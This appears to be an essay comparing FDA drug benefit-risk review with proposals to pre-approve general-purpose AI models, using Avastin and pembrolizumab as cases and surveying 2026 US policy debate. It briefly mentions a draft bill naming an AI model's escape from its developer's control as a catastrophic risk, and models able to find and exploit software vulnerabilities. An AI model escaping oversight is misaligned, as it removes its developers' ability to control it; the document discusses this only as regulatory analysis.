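# Drug benefit-risk review and the release of general-purpose AI models with no defined use

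## How drug review ties a verdict to a stated use

In the United States, a company may sell a new drug only after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it for a stated disease in stated patients, which is called the drug's indication. In a benefit-risk assessment, FDA reviewers judge whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks under the conditions of use on its label, taking into account the treatments those patients already have. A general-purpose AI model has no indication. The same model can summarise a contract, write software, tutor a child or help plan a fraud, and its developer built it for none of these tasks in particular. Could anything serve the same purpose as an indication for such a model, and would judging the model one use at a time distort the verdict on releasing it?

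The problem is hardest for open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download, which is called an open release. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model, retrain it and pass it on. A company that keeps its weights private and sells access can monitor how customers use the model and cut them off, but a developer cannot do either with people who run their own copies.

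### The legal test

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA may approve a new drug only if it finds the drug safe and effective under the conditions of use "prescribed, recommended, or suggested" in the labelling. The label states the indication, the dose, the warnings and which patients should not take the drug. The finding therefore applies only to the use the label describes, and a company that wants it to cover more must submit evidence to support a broader label.

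To show that a drug is effective, the company (the sponsor, in the FDA's vocabulary) needs substantial evidence that the drug does what the sponsor claims. The FDA's guidance for industry, *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), explains that because all drugs can have adverse effects, a sponsor shows that a drug is safe by showing that its benefits outweigh its risks. A short companion summary, the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biologic Products*, presents this as the agency's interpretation of the word "safe" in the statute.

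A laboratory therefore could not establish safety, in this sense, from the molecule alone. A drug that destroys bone marrow cells may be safe for treating leukaemia and unsafe for treating hay fever, even though every toxicology result is the same. The FDA's verdict holds for a stated use, population and set of alternatives, and the FDA has given no verdict outside them. This feature of drug law can be called anchoring.

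Reviewers also judge whether benefits will outweigh risks across the whole population of patients the indication covers, and the FDA concedes that this can conflict with what an individual patient and doctor would choose. Some patients may want a drug and may even do well on it, but the agency will still refuse approval if the risk is serious, most patients would gain little, and no test can identify those who would gain more. In a few cases, reviewers also consider effects beyond the patients, such as the spread of disease for vaccines and misuse by other people for controlled substances such as opioids.

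### The framework, row by row

In 2012 Congress required the FDA to use a structured framework for weighing benefits and risks, and added that this should not alter the criteria for approval. The framework is a table with four main rows: the condition, the current treatment options, the benefit, and the risk and its management. For each row, reviewers record evidence and uncertainties in one column and conclusions and reasons in another. A closing statement draws the rows together. The first half of the table covers the patients and their alternatives, before anything about the drug.

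In the row on the condition, reviewers record the drug's intended medical use, the intended patients and the aspects of the disease that matter most to those patients, such as how long it lasts, how it progresses, how it affects daily life and how often it kills. The intended use, or indication, determines who will take the drug, and therefore much of the risk that reviewers will tolerate. Jim Smith, then director of the FDA's Office of New Drug Policy, said on the FDA's *Guidance Recap Podcast* that patients with serious conditions are often willing to accept greater risks from a medicine, especially if existing treatments do little for them. He said there is much less tolerance for risk in a medicine that large numbers of healthy people would take for a mild complaint that would clear up anyway.

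The row on current treatment options covers approved drugs, the standard of care, drugs prescribed off-label (for uses not on the label) and treatments that are not drugs. Reviewers note how well each option works, how toxic it is and which patients it fails. The indication therefore determines the comparator, which is what reviewers weigh the new drug's benefits and risks against. The same side effect may be acceptable for patients who have no other treatment but unacceptable for patients who can choose among several milder drugs. When it is critical to know that a new drug does not compare badly with an approved one, the FDA suggests that the sponsor include the comparison in the trial by giving the approved drug to a control group.

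Reviewers next assess the benefit. The indication determines the endpoint, which is the outcome that a trial measures. Longer survival, for example, is an obvious endpoint for metastatic cancer but a useless one for eczema. Some endpoints directly measure how patients feel or function, or how long they live. Others are surrogates, such as the size of a tumour on a scan, which stand in for a direct benefit and may or may not predict it. Reviewers ask whether the endpoint captures something that matters to patients, how large the effect is and how long it lasts. They also check how the effect varies between patients, since a few may live for years even when the average benefit is modest, and whether the patients in the trial resemble those who will later receive the drug. Reviewers can't answer these questions without knowing which disease the drug is meant to treat.

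In the last row, reviewers record each adverse event's severity, frequency and reversibility. They also assess how certain it is that the drug caused the event, and whether a doctor could predict it, monitor for it or prevent it. The row also covers misuse and accidental exposure. Reviewers then consider how to reduce the risk. The options range from statements on the label, including the boxed warning, to a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, a programme of safeguards that the FDA can require in addition to the label. A drug's hazards come from the molecule, but how often they occur depends on who takes it, at what dose and for how long. The level of risk that reviewers will accept depends on the disease and the alternatives.

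Every row involves uncertainty, and the indication also determines how much of it the FDA will accept. For a serious disease with few treatments, the agency may accept greater uncertainty about benefit or risk, and for serious rare diseases it may accept smaller trials, provided that the evidence of effectiveness still meets the legal standard. It is unlikely to accept as much uncertainty about benefit or risk for a mild disease that other drugs already treat.

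Because the verdict applies to the indication, a sponsor can sometimes turn a refusal into an approval by changing the indication without changing the drug. The FDA says that approval of a drug with serious risks can be supported by finding a subgroup in which the benefits outweigh the risks, even though they do not in the wider population. The subgroup might be defined by age, disease severity or genetics, and the sponsor then writes the indication for it.

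The FDA calls the assessment a qualitative, subjective judgment that quantitative analyses can inform but not determine. That judgment can change after approval. Smith's example in the FDA podcast was natalizumab, a drug for relapsing multiple sclerosis. A few months after its approval, two patients taking it developed a life-threatening brain infection that nobody had seen in the trials. The sponsor withdrew the drug and stopped its studies. After a safety review and a public meeting of outside advisers, the FDA allowed natalizumab back on the market, with a requirement that doctors evaluate patients regularly and a further safety study. The infection was still a danger, but the agency had concluded that the drug's benefits for this disease justified the risk.

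The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union, sets out the same information in an effects table. Its assessors list a drug's most important favourable effects, then its most important unfavourable ones. For each effect they give a short description, the unit of measurement, the results in the treatment and control groups, and a note on the uncertainties and the strength of the evidence. Each table covers one product in one indication. Assessors choose the rows to reflect what matters in that disease, and the control column gives the results for the comparator. As with the American framework, readers weigh the benefits and risks themselves. The FDA mentions effects tables as one format sponsors may use to present their own results.

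### Bevacizumab: one drug, several verdicts

Bevacizumab, which Genentech sells as Avastin, is an antibody that limits a tumour's blood supply by blocking a signal for blood vessel growth. The FDA first approved it in February 2004, for metastatic colorectal cancer, and later added indications in lung cancer, kidney cancer and glioblastoma, a brain cancer. In February 2008 the agency added metastatic breast cancer. That indication was for use with the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel in patients who had HER2-negative tumours (those without an excess of the growth receptor HER2) and had not yet had chemotherapy for metastatic disease.

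Avastin received accelerated approval for breast cancer. *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval* (Karst, 2011) explains that this route allows the FDA to rely on a surrogate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict a clinical benefit, if the sponsor commits to confirming the benefit in further studies. The surrogate was progression-free survival, the time that a patient lives before the cancer grows or spreads. The evidence came from one trial, E2100, which found a median gain of 5.5 months. The agency's outside advisers had voted 5 to 4 against approval, partly because they doubted that slower tumour growth was worth much to patients who neither lived longer nor felt better. Two other trials already under way, AVADO and RIBBON-1, were to test whether the drug had a clinical benefit.

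Vitry, Nguyen and colleagues (2015) assembled the results in *Regulatory withdrawal of medicines marketed with uncertain benefits*. Every comparison in the table is between chemotherapy with bevacizumab and the same chemotherapy without it. A hazard ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 0.48 for progression means that, at any given time, the cancer was progressing at about half the rate seen in the control group.

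| Trial and chemotherapy | Patients enrolled | Gain in median progression-free survival | Hazard ratio for progression or death (95% interval) | Hazard ratio for death (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2100, paclitaxel | 722 | 5.5 months | 0.48 (0.39–0.61) | 0.87 (0.72–1.05) |
| AVADO, docetaxel | 736 | 0.9 months | 0.62 (0.48–0.79) | 1.00 (0.76–1.32) |
| RIBBON-1, taxane or anthracycline | 622 | 1.2 months | 0.64 (0.52–0.80) | 1.11 (0.86–1.43) |
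| RIBBON-1, capecitabine | 615 | 2.9 months | 0.69 (0.56–0.84) | 0.88 (0.69–1.13) |

Bevacizumab slowed the disease in all three trials, and chance is an unlikely explanation, but the effect was smaller in the two trials after E2100. E2100's investigators had stopped the trial early, after 357 of the 546 planned events. Richard Pazdur, who headed the FDA's cancer drug office, argued in his recommendation to withdraw the approval, *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication* (2010), that an estimate from such an interim analysis is less stable and may be a "random high". He found no clinical or laboratory evidence for the rival explanation, that bevacizumab works unusually well with paclitaxel, the partner drug used only in E2100. A later trial of the same combination, MERiDiAN, largely supports Pazdur. *Antiangiogenic therapy in breast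 cancer* reports that median progression-free survival in MERiDiAN was 11.0 months with bevacizumab and 8.8 months without, a gain of 2.2 months.

The survival evidence is compatible with either no effect or a small benefit from bevacizumab. Rossari, Metzger-Filho and colleagues (2012), in *Bevacizumab and Breast Cancer*, pooled the three trials, with 2,695 patients, and found a hazard ratio for death of 0.95 (interval 0.85 to 1.06). About 40 percent of the patients in AVADO and 60 percent in RIBBON-1 received bevacizumab later in their treatment, which could have masked a difference between the groups. But E2100 allowed no such crossover and did not find a significant gain either. Rossari and colleagues also cite an analysis of individual patient records in which 82 percent of patients on bevacizumab were alive after one year, against 77 percent of the others, although median survival did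 not improve. Because the legal test requires the sponsor to show the benefit, this doubt counts against the sponsor.

The harms were clearer. In the pooled safety data that Vitry and colleagues report, 37 percent of patients on bevacizumab and chemotherapy had a severe, life-threatening or fatal adverse event, against 23 percent on chemotherapy alone. Severe high blood pressure accounted for much of the difference (9 against 1.2 percent). Patients on bevacizumab also had higher rates of fever with a dangerously low white cell count (6.5 against 3.5 percent), arterial clots, which include strokes and heart attacks (1.6 against 0.3 percent), and severe bleeding (1.5 against 0.4 percent). The effect on deaths is less clear. Pazdur attributed the deaths of 0.8 to 1.2 percent of trial patients to bevacizumab, while Vitry and colleagues give an overall rate of treatment-related death of 1.8 percent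 both with and without the drug.

Each step in the FDA's reasoning from these figures to a verdict depended on the indication. Metastatic breast cancer is essentially incurable, with a median survival of 18 to 24 months, and Pazdur took the goals of treatment to be relieving symptoms and prolonging life without reducing its quality. Since 1999 the agency had recommended overall survival as the endpoint for a first treatment in this disease. The women in the trials had few or no symptoms when they enrolled, so there was little for the drug to relieve. About 80 percent of the recorded progressions were changes in measurable tumours, seen mainly on scans. The most recently approved alternatives for first treatment, gemcitabine with paclitaxel (2004) and trastuzumab with chemotherapy (1998), had been approved on the basis of gains in both survival and progression-free survival. Pazdur contrasted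 those gains with the results for the drug under review, which delayed progression on scans by one to three months, had not been proven to improve survival or symptoms, and markedly increased severe toxicity.

Genentech asked for a hearing, and in its notice the FDA (2011) recorded that both sides accepted the label's account of the drug's dangers as fair and accurate. Genentech argued that bevacizumab's benefits in breast cancer outweighed those risks, not that the drug was safe "in the abstract" for these patients, and the FDA framed the safety issue the same way. Six advisers heard the evidence in June 2011 and voted unanimously for withdrawal. Commissioner Margaret Hamburg revoked the indication effective 18 November 2011. Pink Sheet's *Avastin Decision Leaves Lingering Uncertainty As To Threshold Level Of Progression-Free Survival* noted that she declined to name a minimum gain in progression-free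 survival that would have been enough, although drug companies wanted one.

A year later, the label, the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, still listed the drug's other indications, four cancers, all under a single boxed warning about gut perforations, wounds that fail to heal and severe bleeding. In colorectal cancer, those same risks could be weighed against a survival gain. In one trial, patients who took the drug with chemotherapy lived a median of 20.3 months, compared with 15.6 months for those on chemotherapy alone.

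Even within one organ, the wording of the indication follows the evidence closely. Bevacizumab's label covers colorectal cancer that has spread, but states that the drug is not for use as an additional treatment after surgery for colon cancer. In lung cancer, the label covers only the non-squamous types. Among patients who received the drug, serious or fatal bleeding in the lungs had occurred in 4 of 13 with squamous tumours and 2 of 53 with other types.

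The glioblastoma approval is harder to explain. According to the FDA label, it rested on the rate at which tumours shrank, and no data showed longer survival or milder symptoms. This evidence appears weaker than what the agency had just found inadequate in breast cancer. But the glioblastoma patients were adults whose disease had progressed despite earlier treatment, and the FDA had accepted scan-based endpoints in such settings before, including for breast cancer that had stopped responding to other drugs. Under its guidance, reviewers accept more uncertainty when patients have few options left. The glioblastoma approval was also an accelerated approval. One can still think that the agency was too lenient in one disease or too strict in the other. Rossari and colleagues note that agencies in several other countries continued to approve bevacizumab as a first treatment for advanced breast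 cancer. Tying a review to a stated use settles what reviewers are judging, but they must still decide how much a two-month delay in disease progression is worth.

At the hearing, women who opposed the decision credited bevacizumab with their survival and called themselves "super-responders". The FDA addressed such accounts in *Questions and Answers about Avastin* (2010), saying that it decides for the population with the disease and that a patient's own account cannot separate the effect of bevacizumab from that of the chemotherapy she took with it. If Genentech could find a group of patients in whom the benefits outweighed the risks, the FDA would consider adding that group to the label, but the trials had revealed no marker that would identify one.

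### Pembrolizumab: how broad an indication can become

Researchers found a marker for another cancer drug, pembrolizumab, and it widened the drug's indication. Pembrolizumab releases a brake on the immune system's attack on tumours. Some tumours can no longer correct copying errors in their DNA, so they accumulate mutations that make them easier for the immune system to recognise. Laboratories detect this fault directly, as mismatch repair deficiency, or by the traces it leaves in DNA, as high microsatellite instability. The fault is best known in colorectal cancer but occurs in tumours of many organs.

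In May 2017 the FDA granted pembrolizumab accelerated approval for solid tumours with this fault, wherever in the body they had started. It was the first time the agency had approved a cancer drug based on a biomarker rather than the organ where the cancer began. The evidence came from 149 patients in five trials without control groups. Ninety of the patients had colorectal cancer, and the other 59 had one of 14 other cancers, an average of about four patients per cancer. Tumours shrank substantially or disappeared in 39.6 percent of patients (95% confidence interval 31.7 to 47.9), and 78 percent of those responses lasted six months or longer. The response rate was 36 percent in colorectal cancer and 46 percent in the other cancers combined.

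No sponsor could have won separate approvals for those 14 cancers with only about four patients for each. The FDA could generalise because there was a biological reason to expect the drug to work against the same fault in any organ, and because the results in colorectal and other cancers were similar. A comparably broad verdict on a general-purpose model would need some such common factor that makes results from tested uses informative about untested ones.

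The indication was broad, but it still gave the review as definite a use to judge as a narrow one would. It covered adults and children whose tumours had the marker, had spread or were beyond surgery, and had progressed after earlier treatment. It excluded patients whose tumours lacked the marker, even if they had cancer of the same organ at the same stage. The endpoint was the rate and duration of tumour response, which left effects on survival for later studies. The wording also set the comparator, since patients qualified only if they had no satisfactory alternative treatment or, in colorectal cancer, if three named chemotherapy drugs had already failed them. That lack of alternatives also made it reasonable to accept a drug with serious risks on evidence from 149 patients and no control group.

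## The view that a model with no defined use cannot be reviewed like a drug

Many writers on AI regulation hold that drug review is the wrong pattern for general-purpose models because nothing can define a model's use as even pembrolizumab's broad indication defined that drug's. They are responding to the proposal, made several times since 2023, that such models be reviewed like drugs.

### Calls for an FDA for AI

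Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and prominent critic of the AI industry, recommended an "FDA-like regulatory regime" at a Senate hearing in 2023. It would evaluate large-scale deployment, "balancing risks and benefit" (quoted in Carpenter and Ezell, *An FDA for AI?*, 2024).

On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, used the drug comparison on Fox Business. Goldman (2026), in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, traces his remarks to officials' alarm over Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Hassett said the administration was studying an executive order under which developers would release such models "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug". Taken literally, this would be a benefit-risk test, because the FDA judges a drug's safety by weighing its risks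 against its benefits. Hassett probably did not mean it literally, since he spoke of models that might create vulnerabilities, and the plans that followed addressed only that risk.

The idea lasted about two weeks. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, played down Hassett's remarks, and a leaked draft order asked developers only for voluntary cooperation. According to Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, the draft provided for 90 days of government access to the most capable models before launch and already included a clause saying it should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. Trump still called off the signing on 21 May, the day of the ceremony, saying the order "could have been a blocker", but signed a revised version on 2 June. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the notable change was a cut in the access period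 from 90 days to 30.

Under the order published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency uses classified tests of cyber capability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite that section as authority for a licence, but it does not ban licensing. Congress could still create a licence, and the administration kept its powers under other laws.

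After Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House invoked export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic found the rule so hard to enforce that it shut the models down for several weeks. Londoño's *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the result a licensing system in disguise. But PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) reported in July that Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House AI adviser, had ruled out formal licensing. By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) was describing the administration's still-unpublished August testing framework as "de facto" licensing.

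That same month Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, revived the drug comparison. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* quotes him as saying that convincing the FDA takes "about $1 billion worth of work" and that such a process is the least we should have for AI. In November he told the Guardian, according to Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* (2026), that companies should have to give an independent authority "very good statistical evidence" that a model does more good than harm before they release it. The alternative, he said, was to repeat what happened with thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects, and sue the companies afterwards. Hinton and Marcus were both asking for a benefit-risk test, and the objection about undefined uses applies most strongly to that kind of test.

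No such test was close to becoming law at the end of 2026. Tam's *United States*, a late-November survey of frontier AI rules, found that federal policy was still largely voluntary, with several bipartisan bills for audits and pre-deployment evaluations pending. Democrats had by then won both houses of Congress for the coming term, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. But Trump opposes binding rules, and Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

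### What delay costs

Opponents of pre-approval think the FDA's own history is the best argument against copying it. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a reply to Hassett, uses the heart drug propranolol as its main example. The FDA approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and by the newsletter's account did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. Out of Control cites expert estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. Officials err towards caution, it argues, because the public blames them when a drug does harm but not for the "invisible graveyard" of patients who died waiting. It argues that the same process would do more harm if applied to AI, because a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to approval, while a model often lasts only 10 to 15 months. A general-purpose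 model also has countless safe and valuable uses, rather than a specific one like a drug, so a delay could hold back hospitals, laboratories and software firms at once.

The comparison of times is not quite fair, because the 10 to 15 years include discovery, laboratory work and trials as well as the FDA's review. By the newsletter's figures, the 30 days in the June order would take up 7 to 10 percent of a model's life, and the 90 days in the draft 20 to 30 percent. Those delays matter, but people would still have the previous model in the meantime. Most of the burden would probably come from the testing itself. Carpenter and Ezell say the main burden of drug regulation is already the experiments that companies must run before the agency decides.

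Propranolol had been on sale since 1968, but regulators did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. Researchers can estimate the deaths from such a delay only if they know how much the drug helps in a particular disease and how many patients with that disease went without it. To estimate the harm from delaying an AI model, they would need to know how much it helps in particular uses, compared with the models people already had. Someone who thinks that nobody can assess a model's benefits because its uses are undefined therefore has no basis for saying that delaying it would do more harm than delaying a medicine. Opponents of review can still argue from experience with earlier models that the benefits are probably large. But a regulator could use that evidence too, and Out of Control itself argues that any safety evaluation should count the benefits lost through delay, which would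 in effect make it a benefit-risk assessment.

With an open release, it also matters which mistake is easier to correct. The FDA was able to revoke bevacizumab's breast cancer indication, but a developer can't get a model's weights back after publishing them. A developer who withholds the weights can still publish them later.

Out of Control also objects that paperwork favours large companies over startups, university laboratories and open-source developers, and that a licence for tools that generate speech looks like an unconstitutional prior restraint. If these two objections are sound, they apply equally to licensing a model that only drafts legal letters, because neither depends on the model's uses being undefined.

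### The conditions that approval needs

Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Ezell define approval regulation as a regime in which a firm must test a product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. They ask what had to be true of the drug industry for this to work, and whether the same is true of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

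| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable product | The molecule, which the law defines as a regulated unit | Later changes alter a model's risks, and it is unclear when they create a new product |
| Identifiable firms | High costs and patents make developers easy to find | The original developers are mostly known, but other companies deploy the models and may lack the access or skill to test them |
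| Measurable risks | Known adverse events, such as liver damage, with large samples | No established indicators of catastrophic risk |
| Observable testing | Companies register trials, and outside scientists help to design them | Developers share little and document their tests inconsistently |
| Enforceable rules | Insurers and drug enforcement agencies make unapproved sales hard to hide | Large training runs leave traces at data centres, but small or foreign developers may escape notice |

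The list does not include a stated use. Carpenter and Ezell mention generality as one reason why the risks of AI systems are hard to characterise, but they consider two other obstacles the greatest. Regulators would struggle to enforce rigorous testing and restrictions on release, and AI evaluation lacks the large samples and well-defined risks that drug reviewers work with. Both obstacles concern risk, and most of the right-hand column would still apply even if every developer declared a single purpose for its model.

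They also do not treat the gaps as fatal, and say that nothing in their analysis is "an impossibility result". Drug regulation does not fully meet its own conditions either. They cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies.

### Endpoint, population and product

The AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, made the argument about undefined uses more directly in 2024. It noted that FDA staff and drug companies can settle whether a drug works because they agree on endpoints suited to the disease. It thought both the safety and the efficacy of a base model, on which other companies build their products, were difficult to evaluate because the full range of uses is unknown.

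People who argue this way often treat three claims as one: that a model has no endpoint for measuring benefit, that it has no population, and that it is not stable enough as a product to approve. A model could have any one of these problems without the others.

A general-purpose model has no single endpoint, but researchers could still test it in particular uses. One trial could compare the test scores of pupils who use the model as a mathematics tutor with those of pupils taught in the usual way. Another could count the faults in software written by programmers with and without the model. Each trial would have a sensible endpoint and comparator, but neither would show how well the model serves translators, and there is no obvious way to combine test scores with software faults.

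Benchmarks that score a model on many kinds of task resemble surrogate endpoints, such as progression-free survival in the bevacizumab trials. A high score shows that the model can do the tasks, but it may not predict whether anyone will benefit from the model. Carpenter and Ezell point out that in some fields of medicine regulators now approve most or all new drugs on surrogates, but this came after decades of regulatory experience, and experts still argue about it. Before regulators could rely on benchmarks in this way, they would need studies that connect scores to benefits in many uses. The claim about endpoints is therefore a sound objection to Hinton's demand for statistical proof of net benefit across everything a model might do, but it does not show that evidence of benefit is impossible to collect.

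The claim about population depends more on how the developer distributes the model. The patient who hopes to benefit from a drug usually also bears its side effects. The AI Now Institute stresses that AI is often different, because the organisation that uses a system may apply it to other people. When an employer uses AI to screen job applicants, for example, the employer saves time but the applicants bear the errors. Drug reviewers sometimes consider people who never take the drug, as with vaccines, so harm to third parties does not by itself make a product impossible to review. An open release poses a greater difficulty, because nobody can limit or even count the people who receive the model.

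A developer that keeps its weights private can limit who uses the model. CSIS describes a programme in which Anthropic at first offered Mythos only to selected partners, and the June order also provides for early access for trusted partners. These partners are a population in much the same sense as the patients on a drug label. A reviewer could list them, ask what they do with the model and compare the results with those from their earlier tools. Mythos is as general as other models of its kind, so generality alone doesn't prevent a model from having a defined population.

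AI Now contrasts a drug, which is a fixed object, with AI systems that vary as companies update them and feed them new data. This fits hosted services better than open-weight models. A published file of weights doesn't change, and everyone who downloads it gets the same one. But people can then retrain their copies on new data (fine-tuning) or build them into software that lets the model use tools and work through a task in steps. Either can change what the model is able to do. Carpenter and Ezell explain that this variation complicates the evidence as well as the definition of the product. The FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule, but incident reports about a thousand altered versions of a model are harder to combine.

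Reviewers could treat the published file as the product and test it after altering it in the ways later users are likely to. They would miss any technique that had not yet been invented. This weakness is serious but unrelated to undefined uses. Other people could also alter a published model that only predicted protein shapes, while a company can keep a general-purpose model unchanged on its own servers.

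### Whether the objection reaches risk as well

Of the three claims, only the one about endpoints follows from generality alone, and it concerns benefit. AI Now meant its argument to cover safety too, but reviewers of risk can start from a harm instead of a use, as the June order does with cyberattacks. Anthropic has proposed a broader version of this approach in a draft bill that it shared with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would let the government ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. A judge could apply this test without knowing what else the model was useful for.

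The history of drug law also suggests that a regulator can review risk without reviewing benefit. According to Carpenter and Ezell, the United States began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s but did not require proof of effectiveness until 1962.

A model's generality still limits what a review of risk can establish. Drug reviewers know where most of the danger is likely to lie, but a general-purpose model can do harm in ways that nobody has thought to test. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A test for named harms can justify blocking a model if it finds even one that is grave enough. Passing the test is weaker evidence of safety than an FDA approval, because the model may be dangerous in a way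 the test did not cover.

Someone also has to decide how much risk is too much. FDA reviewers base part of that decision on the drug's indication, but the threshold for a test of risk alone has to come from elsewhere. Anthropic's draft would set one in law, and a threshold as high as $1 billion makes sense only on the assumption that models below it are generally worth having. That assumption is also a judgment about benefit, although Congress would make it once for all models.

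Londoño writes that after the Fable episode, in which officials had neither a stated use nor a published threshold, no one knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. He thinks FDA-style approval is a bad way to govern AI, but he grants that the FDA's decisions are more predictable because it has to base them on technical grounds tied to specific risks.

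### What its holders would do instead

People who accept that drug review does not fit general-purpose models disagree widely about what to use instead. *Out of Control* argues against requiring approval before release, and argues that the government should support voluntary testing, common standards and early access for those who defend computer systems. Its argument rests on the drawbacks of delay at least as much as on undefined uses. Londoño also opposes pre-approval, but he wants Congress to pass a statute that covers only significant risks and subjects regulators to constitutional checks.

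AI Now views the FDA much more favourably. It approves of requiring companies to prove before sale that a product works and is safe. It would review applications most intensively, since their use is known, and require developers of base models to document them. It sees a possible precedent for this division in the FDA's files on drug ingredients. *The AI Race is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), a commentary on health care in The Progressive, makes a similar argument. It lists a hospital that uses AI to support clinical decisions, an insurer that automates denials of care, a teenager who wants mental health advice and a criminal who breaks into a hospital's network. It calls for a separate risk-benefit analysis of each use, although a criminal would not submit one for review.

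For base-model risks, AI Now suggests borrowing from financial regulation, where officials look for weaknesses that could spread through the system and plan for crises. This avoids the problem of endpoints, because a bank supervisor does not need to show that each loan benefits the borrower. But this approach requires an institution to supervise. Carpenter and Ezell report that American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and that regulators track hundreds of indicators for each bank every quarter. Officials could supervise the developer of an open-weight model this way until release, but afterwards they would have no comparable information about the people running copies.

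Carpenter and Ezell recommend policy experiments. Regulators could begin with lighter duties, such as registration and incident reports, and use them to learn which risks they can measure and which rules they can enforce. Drug law developed this way over most of a century, starting with a 1906 act that let officials remove drugs from the market but not block new ones. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the most severe harms might occur before regulators had learned enough to prevent them. Open release makes that problem worse, because a power to remove products, like the one in the 1906 act, does not work on weights that people have already downloaded.

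## The view that each application should be judged, not the weights

Some writers on AI regulation think reviewers should judge each application rather than the model's weights, because nobody can say whether a model is safe or beneficial until someone has used it in a particular setting. When a company builds a recruiting tool or a diagnostic aid on a general-purpose model, it chooses a use, so a reviewer knows whom the product affects, what it should achieve and how people did the job before. This is much of what the FDA learns from a drug's indication.

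### Why safety depends on the setting

The best-known statement of this view is *AI safety is not a model property*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). They argue mainly from misuse. A criminal might ask a model for an email that warns someone of an urgent deadline and tells them to open an attachment. An honest manager could ask for much the same email. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model has no access to, so a developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. Similarly, they argue that a bioterrorist would mostly ask about ordinary laboratory work, so a model that was certain never to help would have to refuse all bioengineering requests.

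They conclude that the main defences should sit where attackers use a model's output, as email companies' scanners already do. They allow some exceptions. Developers should train models to refuse requests for images of child sexual abuse, because such images are harmful whatever anyone does with them. Testing a model on its own also makes sense for some failures that don't involve misuse, such as wrong answers to voters' questions about an election.

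Safety engineers have long assessed each application separately. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) give the example of a humanoid robot that could work in a care home or a factory. In the care home, the designers would need to limit the force it can use on frail residents. In the factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. The car industry has a procedure for analysing a component before anyone knows which vehicle it will go into, but it can be difficult to apply. One of the three advised on an electric motor that manufacturers might fit to every wheel or only at the rear, and they report that covering all the arrangements was more complex than analysing an actual design. A general-purpose model can be used in far more ways than a motor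 can be fitted.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures work best on the model, while others belong to the system around it or the place where people use it. He objected to blanket statements that rule out either. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions to their own view, so much of this dispute is about how many there are.

Events since 2024 suggest that this view has more exceptions than Narayanan and Kapoor thought. They cited an analysis they had contributed to, which found that open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities. Two years later, Mythos's ability to find such vulnerabilities alarmed American officials. The earlier finding concerned the models of its time, and Narayanan and Kapoor had urged testers to watch for models that could automate a complex attack. But testers can measure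 that ability in the model itself, before anyone has built an application.

Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example shows that a model often can't distinguish a harmful request from an innocent one, but it doesn't show that nobody can estimate how much harm a release would do overall. A chemist can't tell from a bag of ammonium nitrate whether a farmer or a bomber will buy it, but a government can estimate what will happen if anyone may buy it, and restrict sales. A developer who publishes weights makes one decision for every setting before seeing any of them. Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to judge benefits and many harms in the setting where they occur, but no good reason to skip judging the release itself.

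### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties, short of outright bans, on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the two ways a system can qualify. It can be a product, or a product's safety component, that needs an outside assessment under the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I, which cover goods such as medical devices, toys and lifts. It can also qualify by having a use listed in Annex III, in areas such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement.

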